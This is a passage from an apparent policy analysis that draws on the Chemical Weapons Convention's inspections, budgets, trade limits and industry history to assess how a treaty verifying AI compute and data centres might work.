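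The number of inspections is also in dispute. India wants more. When the draft budget reduced the 2026 total to 210, India argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the OPCW could afford 241 without increasing its budget.

The adopted budget supports India's position. OPCW (2025) set aside €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027, with 31 more industry inspections in the second year. Even if those inspections accounted for the whole increase, they would cost about €31,000 each. Restoring them a year earlier would therefore have cost about €1 million, or just over 1% of the 2026 budget of €82.9 million.

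### Plans without cash

Lack of money or unsafe travel can prevent approved inspections from taking place. In March 2026 the OPCW warned that it might not complete the year's plan because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries. By 10 March, however, inspectors had completed about 45 of the 210 visits, slightly more than an even pace would require.

Late payment then became the larger problem. When the budget was adopted, 32 governments were already in arrears, and late dues in 2025 had forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserve. By October 2026 it had received less than 65% of the year's dues, according to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026). That month Sabrina Dallafior, Director-General since July, warned that the organisation might have to curtail core activities, according to Homeland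 Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

Dallafior told the annual Conference of the States Parties, which opened on 23 November, that about €20 million, a quarter of the budget, was still missing. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The €8 million reserve was gone. By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution, the chemical weapons expert Gregory Koblentz said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the shortfall.

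A pause in December could remove a noticeable part of the year's inspections. In 2025 the OPCW had completed 154 inspections by early October, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), and it completed the other 46 by the end of December, at roughly 16 a month.

The revised budget for 2027 nevertheless kept the target of 241. The Executive Council had supported it unanimously in October. Britain welcomed it in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, and called for substantial reform of verification at the treaty's next review conference, in 2028. Governments were planning more inspections for 2027 in the same week that the Director-General announced a pause because they had not paid for 2026.

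An AI inspectorate would be even more vulnerable if its largest funder also had the most data centres to inspect. That country could weaken the inspectorate by paying late, even if it allowed every inspection.

Charging a fee for each large site would spread the risk. Countries already reimburse the OPCW for verifying the destruction of their chemical weapons and former weapons factories. A yearly fee of $1 million would be about 0.03% of the price of 100,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $3.1 billion at the price Scher and colleagues gave for 16 of them. If national governments collected the fees a year in advance, inspectors would have time to find other money when a bill went unpaid.

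### Seven years and out

The OPCW limits most professional staff to seven years of service. The limit spreads jobs among nationalities and prevents a permanent bureaucracy from forming, but inspectors leave just when they have become experienced. If all 100 inspectors stayed for exactly seven years, about 14 would leave every year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already causes a brain drain. Governments have looked for ways to relax it, and the rehiring of inspectors was on the OPCW Executive Council's agenda in October 2024.

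Both replacement inspectors and those who stay need training. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 inspectors spent 984 days on courses, or about 19 days each. An AI inspectorate would need at least as much training because the machines and methods change faster.

Fixed terms for inspectors may suit AI better than chemistry, because somebody who left a frontier developer seven years ago would know little about how it trains models now. But a departing AI inspector could easily go to work for a company they had inspected, or for its rival. An AI agreement would therefore need a waiting period before former inspectors could join a frontier developer, as well as secrecy agreements like the OPCW's.

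### How many AI inspectors?

Nobody has published a complete list of AI data centres. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, listed about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these provided only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Owners often do not disclose the size and location of their clusters, and several clusters may share a site. An inspectorate would therefore need declarations before it could know its workload.

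The estimate below assumes 2,350 sites. The smallest have about 1,300 H100-equivalent chips, the Tier 3 threshold in the earlier example. The day counts include travel and writing the report.

| Site size | Sites | Visits per site each year | Inspectors per visit | Days per visit | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 chips | 50 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 chips | 300 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7,200 |
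| 1,300 to 10,000 chips | 2,000 | 1 in 20 years | 3 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Total | 2,350 | | | | 20,700 |

If each inspector spent 120 days a year on visits and the rest of the working year on training, preparation and studying declarations, the inspectorate would need about 173 inspectors. That is probably too few, because each would go on about 16 visits a year, compared with six industry inspections for an OPCW inspector.

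The largest sites are only 2% of all sites but account for 58% of the work. Visiting them monthly would bring the total workload to 44,700 inspector-days and the staff to about 373. By contrast, doubling visits to the smallest sites would add only 13 inspectors. The number of small sites would have a much larger effect on staffing under the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If that limit added 50,000 sites and inspectors visited one in twenty each year, the inspectorate would need more than 300 additional people.

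The reason for four visits a year is the length of a training run, though that many may seem excessive by chemical standards. If a run lasts 90 days, one visit on a random day of the year has about a 25% chance of falling during it. Inspectors could still find a finished run in the job logs, much as chemical inspectors review past years' records, but the developer would have had months to alter the logs, and interviews would depend on people's memories.

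Nuclear inspections are a precedent for frequent checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or about two per facility. The OPCW averages one visit per site every 24 years across its four classes of site. A site that trains frontier models should be inspected at closer to the nuclear rate, while the chemical rate may be adequate for a university's shared cluster.

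### The chance of reaching a violator

Suppose there are N sites, V of them are violating the treaty, and inspectors choose n different sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one violator is:

P = 1 − C(N − V, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. The fraction is the chance that all the chosen sites are compliant, so 1 minus the fraction is the chance of visiting at least one violator. With only one violator, the formula reduces to n/N, the share of sites visited.

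Suppose two of 40 very large data centres host hidden illegal training runs. If inspectors visit ten of the 40 at random, the chance that they miss both is 30/40 × 29/39, or 56%, so they have a 44% chance of visiting at least one. They would need 27 visits to raise that chance to 90%.

If there were 2,000 smaller sites, again with two violators, 100 visits would give only about a 10% chance of reaching at least one of them. A 90% chance would require 1,368 visits, more than any inspectorate of a realistic size could make every year.

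Far fewer inspections are needed if violations are common. If 5% of the 2,000 sites were cheating, there would be 100 violators, and 45 random visits would be enough for a 90% chance of reaching at least one. Random inspection is therefore a good way to find out whether an industry generally follows the rules, but it would probably miss one or two determined cheats.

Inspectors may visit a violator and still miss the violation. If they notice it only half the time, the 44% chance in the example with 40 sites falls to about 24%. A longer visit to a large site may therefore be worth more than a second short one. The formula covers only declared sites, since an undeclared data centre has no chance of being selected for inspection.

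Companies care about the penalty as well as the chance of being inspected. A 5% yearly chance of inspection might deter a cloud provider that could lose its licence, but it would do little to deter a government that expected to gain a decisive military advantage.

### Competing with the companies for staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives than these engineers do.

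Paying 173 inspectors $105,000 each, the middle of the current salary range, would cost about $18 million a year. At $500,000 each, the total would be about $87 million, nearly as much as the OPCW's entire budget of $91 million.

Most AI inspectors wouldn't need to be senior machine learning engineers. Data centre technicians can count chips, network engineers can examine connections, and accountants can compare logs with bills. If 40 of the 173 inspectors were specialists paid $500,000 and the rest earned $105,000, the total would be about $34 million. This would be affordable, but an international organisation might struggle to justify paying some inspectors almost five times as much as others on the same team.

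Some specialists would accept lower pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired people from frontier developers on government salaries, and an inspector's job would offer unusual access to the technology. Governments could also lend staff for a year or two. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be cheaper still, but it would put a rival's employees inside the data centre being inspected.

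### Could sensors replace visits?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying mainly on remote monitoring, backed up by visits. Inspectors would watch data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and would visit when something looked wrong, when a government asked, or as part of routine checks on the largest sites.

Sensors have an advantage over inspectors in monitoring training runs because they can operate every day of the year. The closest human equivalent is for inspectors to live at the site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Putting 30 inspectors at each of the 50 largest data centres would take 1,500 people.

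Monitoring could also greatly improve the choice of sites. With 2,000 sites, one violator and 100 random visits, inspectors have a 5% chance of reaching the violator. Suppose sensor data let them draw up a shortlist of 200 suspicious sites, with an 80% chance that the violator was among them. If they made 75 visits to the shortlist and 25 random visits elsewhere, their chance would rise to about 30%. Without the visits elsewhere, a company that learned how to stay off the shortlist could expect never to be inspected.

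False alarms would reduce this gain. If each of the 2,350 sites set off one every five years, inspectors would have 470 to investigate annually, compared with the 600 visits in the staffing estimate. They could resolve many with a phone call or a request for records, as the OPCW does when two countries' trade figures disagree. Setting the sensors to ignore small anomalies would cut the number of false alarms, but inspectors would then miss more of the smaller training runs.

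People would still have to install the sensors, repair them and check them for tampering. They would also have to visit when a company's explanation for an unusual reading didn't make sense. Remote monitoring could reasonably replace many routine visits to small sites, where the alternative is one visit in twenty years. At the 50 largest sites, it would be safer to keep the quarterly visits until inspectors had several years of evidence that the sensors worked.

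## Can trade limits on non-members be applied to chips and cloud access?

Inspectors can visit only countries that have joined the Convention. To put pressure on other countries, the Convention limits what members may trade with them. An AI treaty could apply similar limits to chips, rented computing and model weights, but only chips have to pass through customs.

### What members may sell to outsiders

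| Class | Trade between members | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, normally with 30 days' notice to the OPCW | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Allowed | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Allowed | Exports need an end-use certificate |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Allowed | No specific limit |

The Schedule 2 ban began three years after the treaty took effect, which gave countries time to join. The ban covers imports as well as exports, according to the summary of American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, so a non-member can't buy a Schedule 2 chemical such as thiodiglycol from a member or sell it to one.

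Chemicals could still reach a non-member through a third country, so the treaty also restricts resale. A country that receives a Schedule 1 chemical may not pass it on to another country, and a member that buys a Schedule 2 chemical may resell it only to other members. For Schedule 3, the treaty text on Acts Online, a legal database, requires a certificate from the buyer's country stating that the chemicals will not be re-transferred and will be used only for permitted purposes. The certificate also lists the quantities, uses, and end users' names and addresses. The UK government's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals* requires signatures from both the end user and an official of the recipient government.

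The certificate gives officials a named user and a quantity to check later, and it makes the buyer's government answerable for a false statement, though a government secretly making weapons would presumably sign one too. Five years into the treaty, governments had to consider stricter rules for Schedule 3 chemicals, but they have never agreed on a ban on selling these chemicals to non-members.

Members exempted weak mixtures from these limits. The Schedule 2 ban doesn't cover a product that contains 1% or less of a part A chemical or 10% or less of a part B chemical, and an exporter needs no certificate for a product that contains 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. Consumer goods packed for retail sale are also exempt. The hypothetical British ink factory could therefore sell a customer in Egypt ink containing 8% thiodiglycol, but not the 65% solution it buys to make the ink. The customer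 would have to process 12.5 tonnes of that ink to extract one tonne of thiodiglycol.

### Did the threat of lost trade bring countries in?

The treaty took effect in April 1997 with 87 members. It had about 135 when the Schedule 2 ban started, 151 at the first review conference in April 2003, and 181 at the end of 2006. The State of Palestine became the 193rd member in 2018.

Membership grew by about 16 countries a year in the three years before the ban and by about five a year in the three years after it. This is consistent with countries hurrying to join before they lost trade. Malaysia and Colombia, for example, ratified in April 2000, the month the ban began. But most of the early joiners had signed in 1993, and some were slow to get the treaty through their parliaments. Growth picked up again without a new trade ban after late 2003, when the OPCW began a campaign to recruit the remaining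 countries and help them write the necessary laws.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out of the treaty, and the Clinton administration repeated the warning when arguing for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. But the threatened sales were only about 1% of American chemical exports, and senators argued about whether inspectors could catch cheats at least as much as they argued about trade.

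The countries of most concern joined for other reasons. Libya joined in 2004 after agreeing with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programmes, and Iraq joined in 2009 under a government formed after the American invasion. Syria had been under the Schedule 2 ban for 13 years when the threat of American air strikes made it join within weeks. The ban hadn't cut off Syria's chemical supplies either. Germany disclosed in 2013 that it had licensed the export of more than 100 tonnes of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006. They included hydrogen fluoride, which isn't on any of the schedules and has many industrial uses, but can also help make sarin.

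Egypt has long refused to join the Convention while Israel remains outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel cites threats from its neighbours as its reason for staying out. Both have chemical industries that would gain from Schedule 2 trade, but their governments evidently value that trade less than their security policies. North Korea, which South Korea believes has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, is already under sanctions much wider than the Convention's trade limits. South Sudan has been independent only since 2011 and has spent much of that time at war, so its main obstacle is probably a shortage of officials to prepare the paperwork rather than a lack of incentive to join.

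Trade limits therefore seem to have led countries to join the treaty sooner if they had an industry to protect and no strong objection to joining. There is little sign that the limits changed the mind of any government that wanted chemical weapons.

### Three things to withhold

An AI treaty would have to decide which goods or services outsiders could not have.

| Layer | Can customs check it? | Who controls the supply? | Can the buyer pass it on? |
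|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | Yes | A few designers, manufacturers and toolmakers | Yes, by smuggling |
| Rented computing | No | Cloud providers, who depend on chip suppliers | Yes, through a reseller or front company |
| Unpublished model weights | No | The developer | Yes, while keeping a copy |
| Published model weights | No | Nobody | Yes, freely |

Trade limits are most promising for chips, because fewer companies control the supply than in chemistry. Nvidia designs the H200, a powerful AI chip, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. TSMC depends on ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed on a limit, a non-member would struggle to find a comparable supplier.

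Taiwan's status would complicate such a treaty. Taiwan has a large chemical industry but can't join the Convention in its own right, because most countries don't recognise it as a state. An AI treaty with the same membership rule would make the main producer of advanced chips a non-member. The World Trade Organization solved this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty could do the same if China accepted it.

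### What the United States has tried

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its most ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would have received almost none. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

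By then the government had begun to license some sales to China. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 chip. The conditions, in the Federal Register (2026), included a cap on shipments at half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before export, and the buyer had to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. These conditions are much stricter than a Schedule 3 certificate.

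Offering access to chips gives a treaty little influence over a government that would rather not buy them. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (The Straits Times) reported that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before stopping in November. Nvidia gave no reason. China had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter.

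### Chips that cross the border anyway

Smugglers have supplied many of the chips that China could not buy legally. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that they moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

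Both estimates extrapolate from known cases, so their wide ranges matter more than their medians. But indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If a tenth of Epoch's median were in one cluster, with each chip running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster could finish a frontier training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about four and a half months.

Another clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Clerical errors may explain part of the $3.2 billion gap, as they often do with chemicals, but probably not all of it.

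Nvidia says it has never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some restricted chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a technology analyst and former Pentagon official, said Nvidia's export control executives admitted to him in 2025 that they hadn't read news reports on smugglers' methods.

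In November BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, along with six other firms in Southeast Asia, because of the risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed and Alibaba, whose Singapore unit is also on the list, have denied wrongdoing, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

Chips have one advantage over chemicals, because software can report their location. Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI computing to install software that verifies where their chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Under a Schedule 3 certificate, the buyer only promises not to pass the goods on, whereas this software could show whether the buyer was keeping that promise.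 It works best on companies that cooperate, though, and a smuggler would try to disable it or buy chips from someone who had never installed it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chip-making machines. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

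### Renting instead of buying

For years BIS advised companies that renting out computing was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them abroad instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

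BIS issued a rule in November without waiting for the law. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre it knows will provide significant computing to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip ran at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, 750 chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

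Several features of the rule would suit a treaty:

- Data centres that share their computing count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between buildings.
- The rule covers chips already installed, if the data centre later starts to serve restricted customers.
- Chip sellers must find out how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.
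- Systems that recommend products or content to consumers are exempt, much as weak mixtures are in the Convention.

A Chinese customer could still rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected data centres, and its rentals alone would not bring any of them to the threshold. The customer couldn't easily train one large model across all three, but it could train several smaller ones or run finished models. A front company with a convincing owner in another country could rent far more.

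Foreign providers have reason to follow the rule because they need the chips. A Malaysian provider that ignores it may be unable to buy the next generation of chips. A provider with enough Chinese chips would have much less to lose by ignoring it, so the control on renting can only be as effective as the control on hardware.

It also has a legal weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. BIS now says its 2023 chip rule already covered these rentals, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice. A treaty written into national law could remove that doubt by naming rented computing.

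### Model weights at the border

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two terabytes, would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send them abroad in about 27 minutes. Customs officers have no realistic chance of stopping them, so a treaty would have to rely on the developer to guard the weights and refuse to send them.

The AI Diffusion Rule included an export control on unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A treaty could restore such a control for members' developers, but a ban on transferring weights would be hard to enforce. An inspector may notice that a resold drum of thiodiglycol is missing from the stock, but a developer that passes on a copy of its weights still has the original.

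Trade limits can't control access to published weights. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, and anyone who downloaded them can keep them. A treaty could bar developers in member countries from publishing future models above some level of danger, though this would hurt researchers and small companies that use open models. It couldn't recall models already published or stop non-members from publishing their own.

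Developers that sell access to a model without publishing its weights have more control, because they can refuse customers by country. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. Customers may hide their location, but the developer can cut off their accounts if it finds out.

### A control without a way in

American chip controls are a poor test of whether a treaty's trade limits would attract members. A country can escape the Convention's limits by joining, declaring its plants and admitting inspectors, but accepting inspections wouldn't free China from the American controls. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

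The United States can also change its controls to get something else it wants. In November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms (International Trade Insights, 2025). A government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors would want to know that the reward couldn't disappear in the next trade negotiation. The bills in Congress would make some controls harder for a president to bargain away, but they would still be one country's law.

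### Would the largest outsider need to join?

If China stayed out of an AI treaty, it would have a large market and its own chip industry. The Business Times commentary says the strongest argument against strict controls is that shutting out Nvidia gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Huawei and its suppliers are some way behind. They reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged that supply insufficient for training frontier models, because many of the chips were defective and several developers had to share them.

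Huawei's output will probably grow, and the prospect of a permanent ban gives China a strong reason to fund that growth. Limits on chip-making machines would slow it more than limits on finished chips, because a factory takes years to build and no other company matches ASML. But ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government would want a good reason to give that up. Trade limits might give the treaty some time, but I see nothing in the history of the Chemical Weapons Convention to suggest that they would make China join, or the United States, which controls much of the supply itself.

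If both countries joined, the limits would be much stronger than the Convention's, because an outsider would have nowhere else to buy frontier chips in quantity. Syria, by contrast, could still find unlisted chemicals in Germany. Refusing to sell might also cost members little while chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's interim chief executive said other customers would buy the chips.

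### What poorer countries would get

A chip agreement between the United States and China could look like a cartel to everyone else. The Convention faced the same suspicion, which Article XI was written to address. It gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Members also promise not to maintain trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty.

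Members have argued about that promise ever since. The Australia Group, an informal body of exporting countries formed in 1985, coordinates controls on chemicals and equipment, including some unscheduled chemicals. Iran, Cuba and others have complained that these controls deny treaty members the free trade that Article XI offers. The group's participants reply that they refuse few sales and that the Convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons. The US Senate made its approval of the treaty conditional on keeping the group's controls. India, long a critic of such groups, joined this one in 2018. The dispute hasn't driven members out of the Convention, but it shows that a country could easily accept AI inspections and still be unable to buy chips.

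American offers so far fall well short of Article XI. Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026) reports that senators of both parties prepared a bill in May 2026 that would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology. The whole fund would buy about 16,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues gave. The bill is meant to win customers away from China, and buyers would gain no right to trade with anyone else.

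Some willing buyers are worse off under the November chip rule. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients there if the seller reports the deal. A Malaysian company must wait for a licence to buy chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can import without one.

A treaty could make a better offer by giving members the right to buy chips for any data centre they had declared and opened to inspection. Suppliers would still refuse a buyer if there were evidence of diversion, but they would have to tell the buyer's government why. Malaysia already seems willing to do part of this. In November its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, two of the first things an inspector would ask for.

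## Why did the chemical industry accept inspection, and would AI companies?

Governments sign treaties, but inspectors work on company property, and an industry that objects strongly enough can persuade its legislature not to ratify. American chemical manufacturers, some of which had made poison gas during the First World War, lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. By 1997 the industry was lobbying for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would bring foreign inspectors into its own plants.

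### How the industry changed sides

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces the change to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members came to own more than 90% of American chemical capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. Its reasons were practical. The industry had stopped making the weapons, so a ban would cost it no sales. Diplomats might agree on a treaty even without the industry's help, and it preferred to influence the text. It also expected good publicity from supporting a ban and terrible publicity from opposing one.

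The association's board made this formal policy in October 1987, and executives from ten large companies began meeting American officials regularly. In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, Australia. They included representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to work with governments towards a ban.

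The Canberra conference's most useful result was an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva, where the diplomats were negotiating. Its members helped write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants and the protections for trade secrets. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's working group, said industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality".

In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts even asked for more inspections. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of every plant worldwide that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Any one plant would have a low chance of a visit, and competitors elsewhere would share the burden. Governments adopted only part of the idea. The United States worried about exposing sensitive military sites,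 and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

Companies also had a selfish reason to prefer routine inspections. If inspectors already visited a company's plants, other governments would have less reason to demand a challenge inspection, which implies suspicion.

### Practising on real factories

Governments tested the procedures before they agreed to them. By 1993 they had held more than 200 trial inspections at their own facilities and at commercial plants. The Office of Technology Assessment describes three at American companies:

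- In February 1989 officials practised a routine inspection at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia. It made a Schedule 2 chemical that has commercial uses but can also become a nerve agent.
- In March 1990 they went to the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which made thiodiglycol. They practised the whole sequence, from the initial declaration to a routine inspection.
- In September 1990 they simulated a challenge inspection at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana and negotiated how much the inspectors could see.

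The company in the first trial spent about 100 hours of staff time on it, at a cost of $10,000. Industry representatives warned that a real visit by foreigners might cost more. Other estimates, most from an April 1997 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, were much higher.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First American trial | Staff time for one inspection | $10,000 |
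| Dixie Chemical, a small Texas manufacturer | One inspection, judging by visits from environmental regulators | Up to $50,000 |
| Sterling Chemicals | Preparing for and managing one inspection | At least $200,000 to $300,000 |
| US Department of Defense | One inspection of a large site with secret or highly proprietary work | $200,000 to $500,000 |
| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner | A year's compliance at three refineries | Up to $500,000 |

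The refiner's estimate is the least convincing. The refiner named seven chemicals it expected to report, among them chlorine, ammonia and sulphuric acid. None of the seven is on the schedules, none is an organic chemical, and the treaty's rules largely exempt oil refining. The Pentagon's range may also be too high for most companies. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the range included one-off expenses and probably overestimated the staff needed, and that costs would fall as plants gained experience.

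A company's expected cost depends on how likely an inspection is as well as how much each one costs. Senator Joe Biden, who supported the treaty, told the hearing that about 100 American facilities would have duties under Schedule 3 and up to 1,800 companies would have to declare unlisted organic chemicals. The treaty allows at most 20 inspections a year in these two classes combined. If all 1,900 were equally likely to be inspected, a $50,000 visit would cost Dixie an average of about $530 a year. Even at $300,000 a visit, the average would be under $3,200, although a company might also spend money preparing for an inspection that never came.

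### The companies that objected

Despite this long involvement, the CMA had to persuade senators that its support was real. In *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997), an executive of the association complained that senators acted surprised whenever he told them the chemical industry wanted the treaty.

Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and a fierce opponent of the treaty, argued that the CMA spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect 3,000 to 8,000. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee the week before that large companies could cope with regulation far better than small ones, so regulation helped them keep competitors out. The CMA's president, Fred Webber, replied that a third of its members had annual sales below $100 million.

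Some of the smaller companies were mistaken about what the treaty would do to them. Wayne Spears, who owned a plastic pipe-fitting business with 1,100 employees, told the senators he would postpone an expansion because of it. Biden answered that the business would face no routine inspections. Sterling Chemicals took both sides. One of its executives signed the CMA board's letter of support the day before the company, in another letter that was read out at the hearing, called foreign inspectors' access to its data unacceptable.

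Dixie's objection was more serious. Ralph Johnson, its vice president for environmental affairs, expected no great trouble from the paperwork, but he worried that an inspector watching a reactor could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time. Makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene have less to fear, because anyone can license the technology and companies compete mainly on scale and location. But Dixie made small batches of speciality chemicals by methods it had developed itself, and those methods gave it most of its advantage.

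Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, gave evidence that such secrets could escape. In one trial, investigators found some ingredients of classified formulas in soil and water samples taken near buildings that made rocket propellant. Similar samples from outside the buildings at a chemical plant showed what the company was making and some details of how. Inspectors could set their instruments to look only for scheduled chemicals, but Bailey argued that a spy could take a sample home hidden in a device disguised as a pen.

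A Commerce Department official, William Reinsch, replied that the government could reject unsuitable inspectors and negotiate what the others could see. This wouldn't stop a determined spy, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that inspections might increase the threat only slightly, since spies already had many other ways to steal industrial secrets. The lack of any publicly known theft from a factory since then supports that judgement.

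Opponents also argued that inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court had allowed inspections without a warrant in heavily regulated industries, such as mining, if the law made them regular and necessary. But in a 1986 case brought by Dow Chemical, it indicated that chemical companies kept some right to privacy. The Senate avoided the problem by requiring warrants when a company refuses consent. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* credits this compromise to Helms and the majority leader, Trent Lott. AI companies would have a stronger case for demanding warrants, because they have no comparable history of close regulation.

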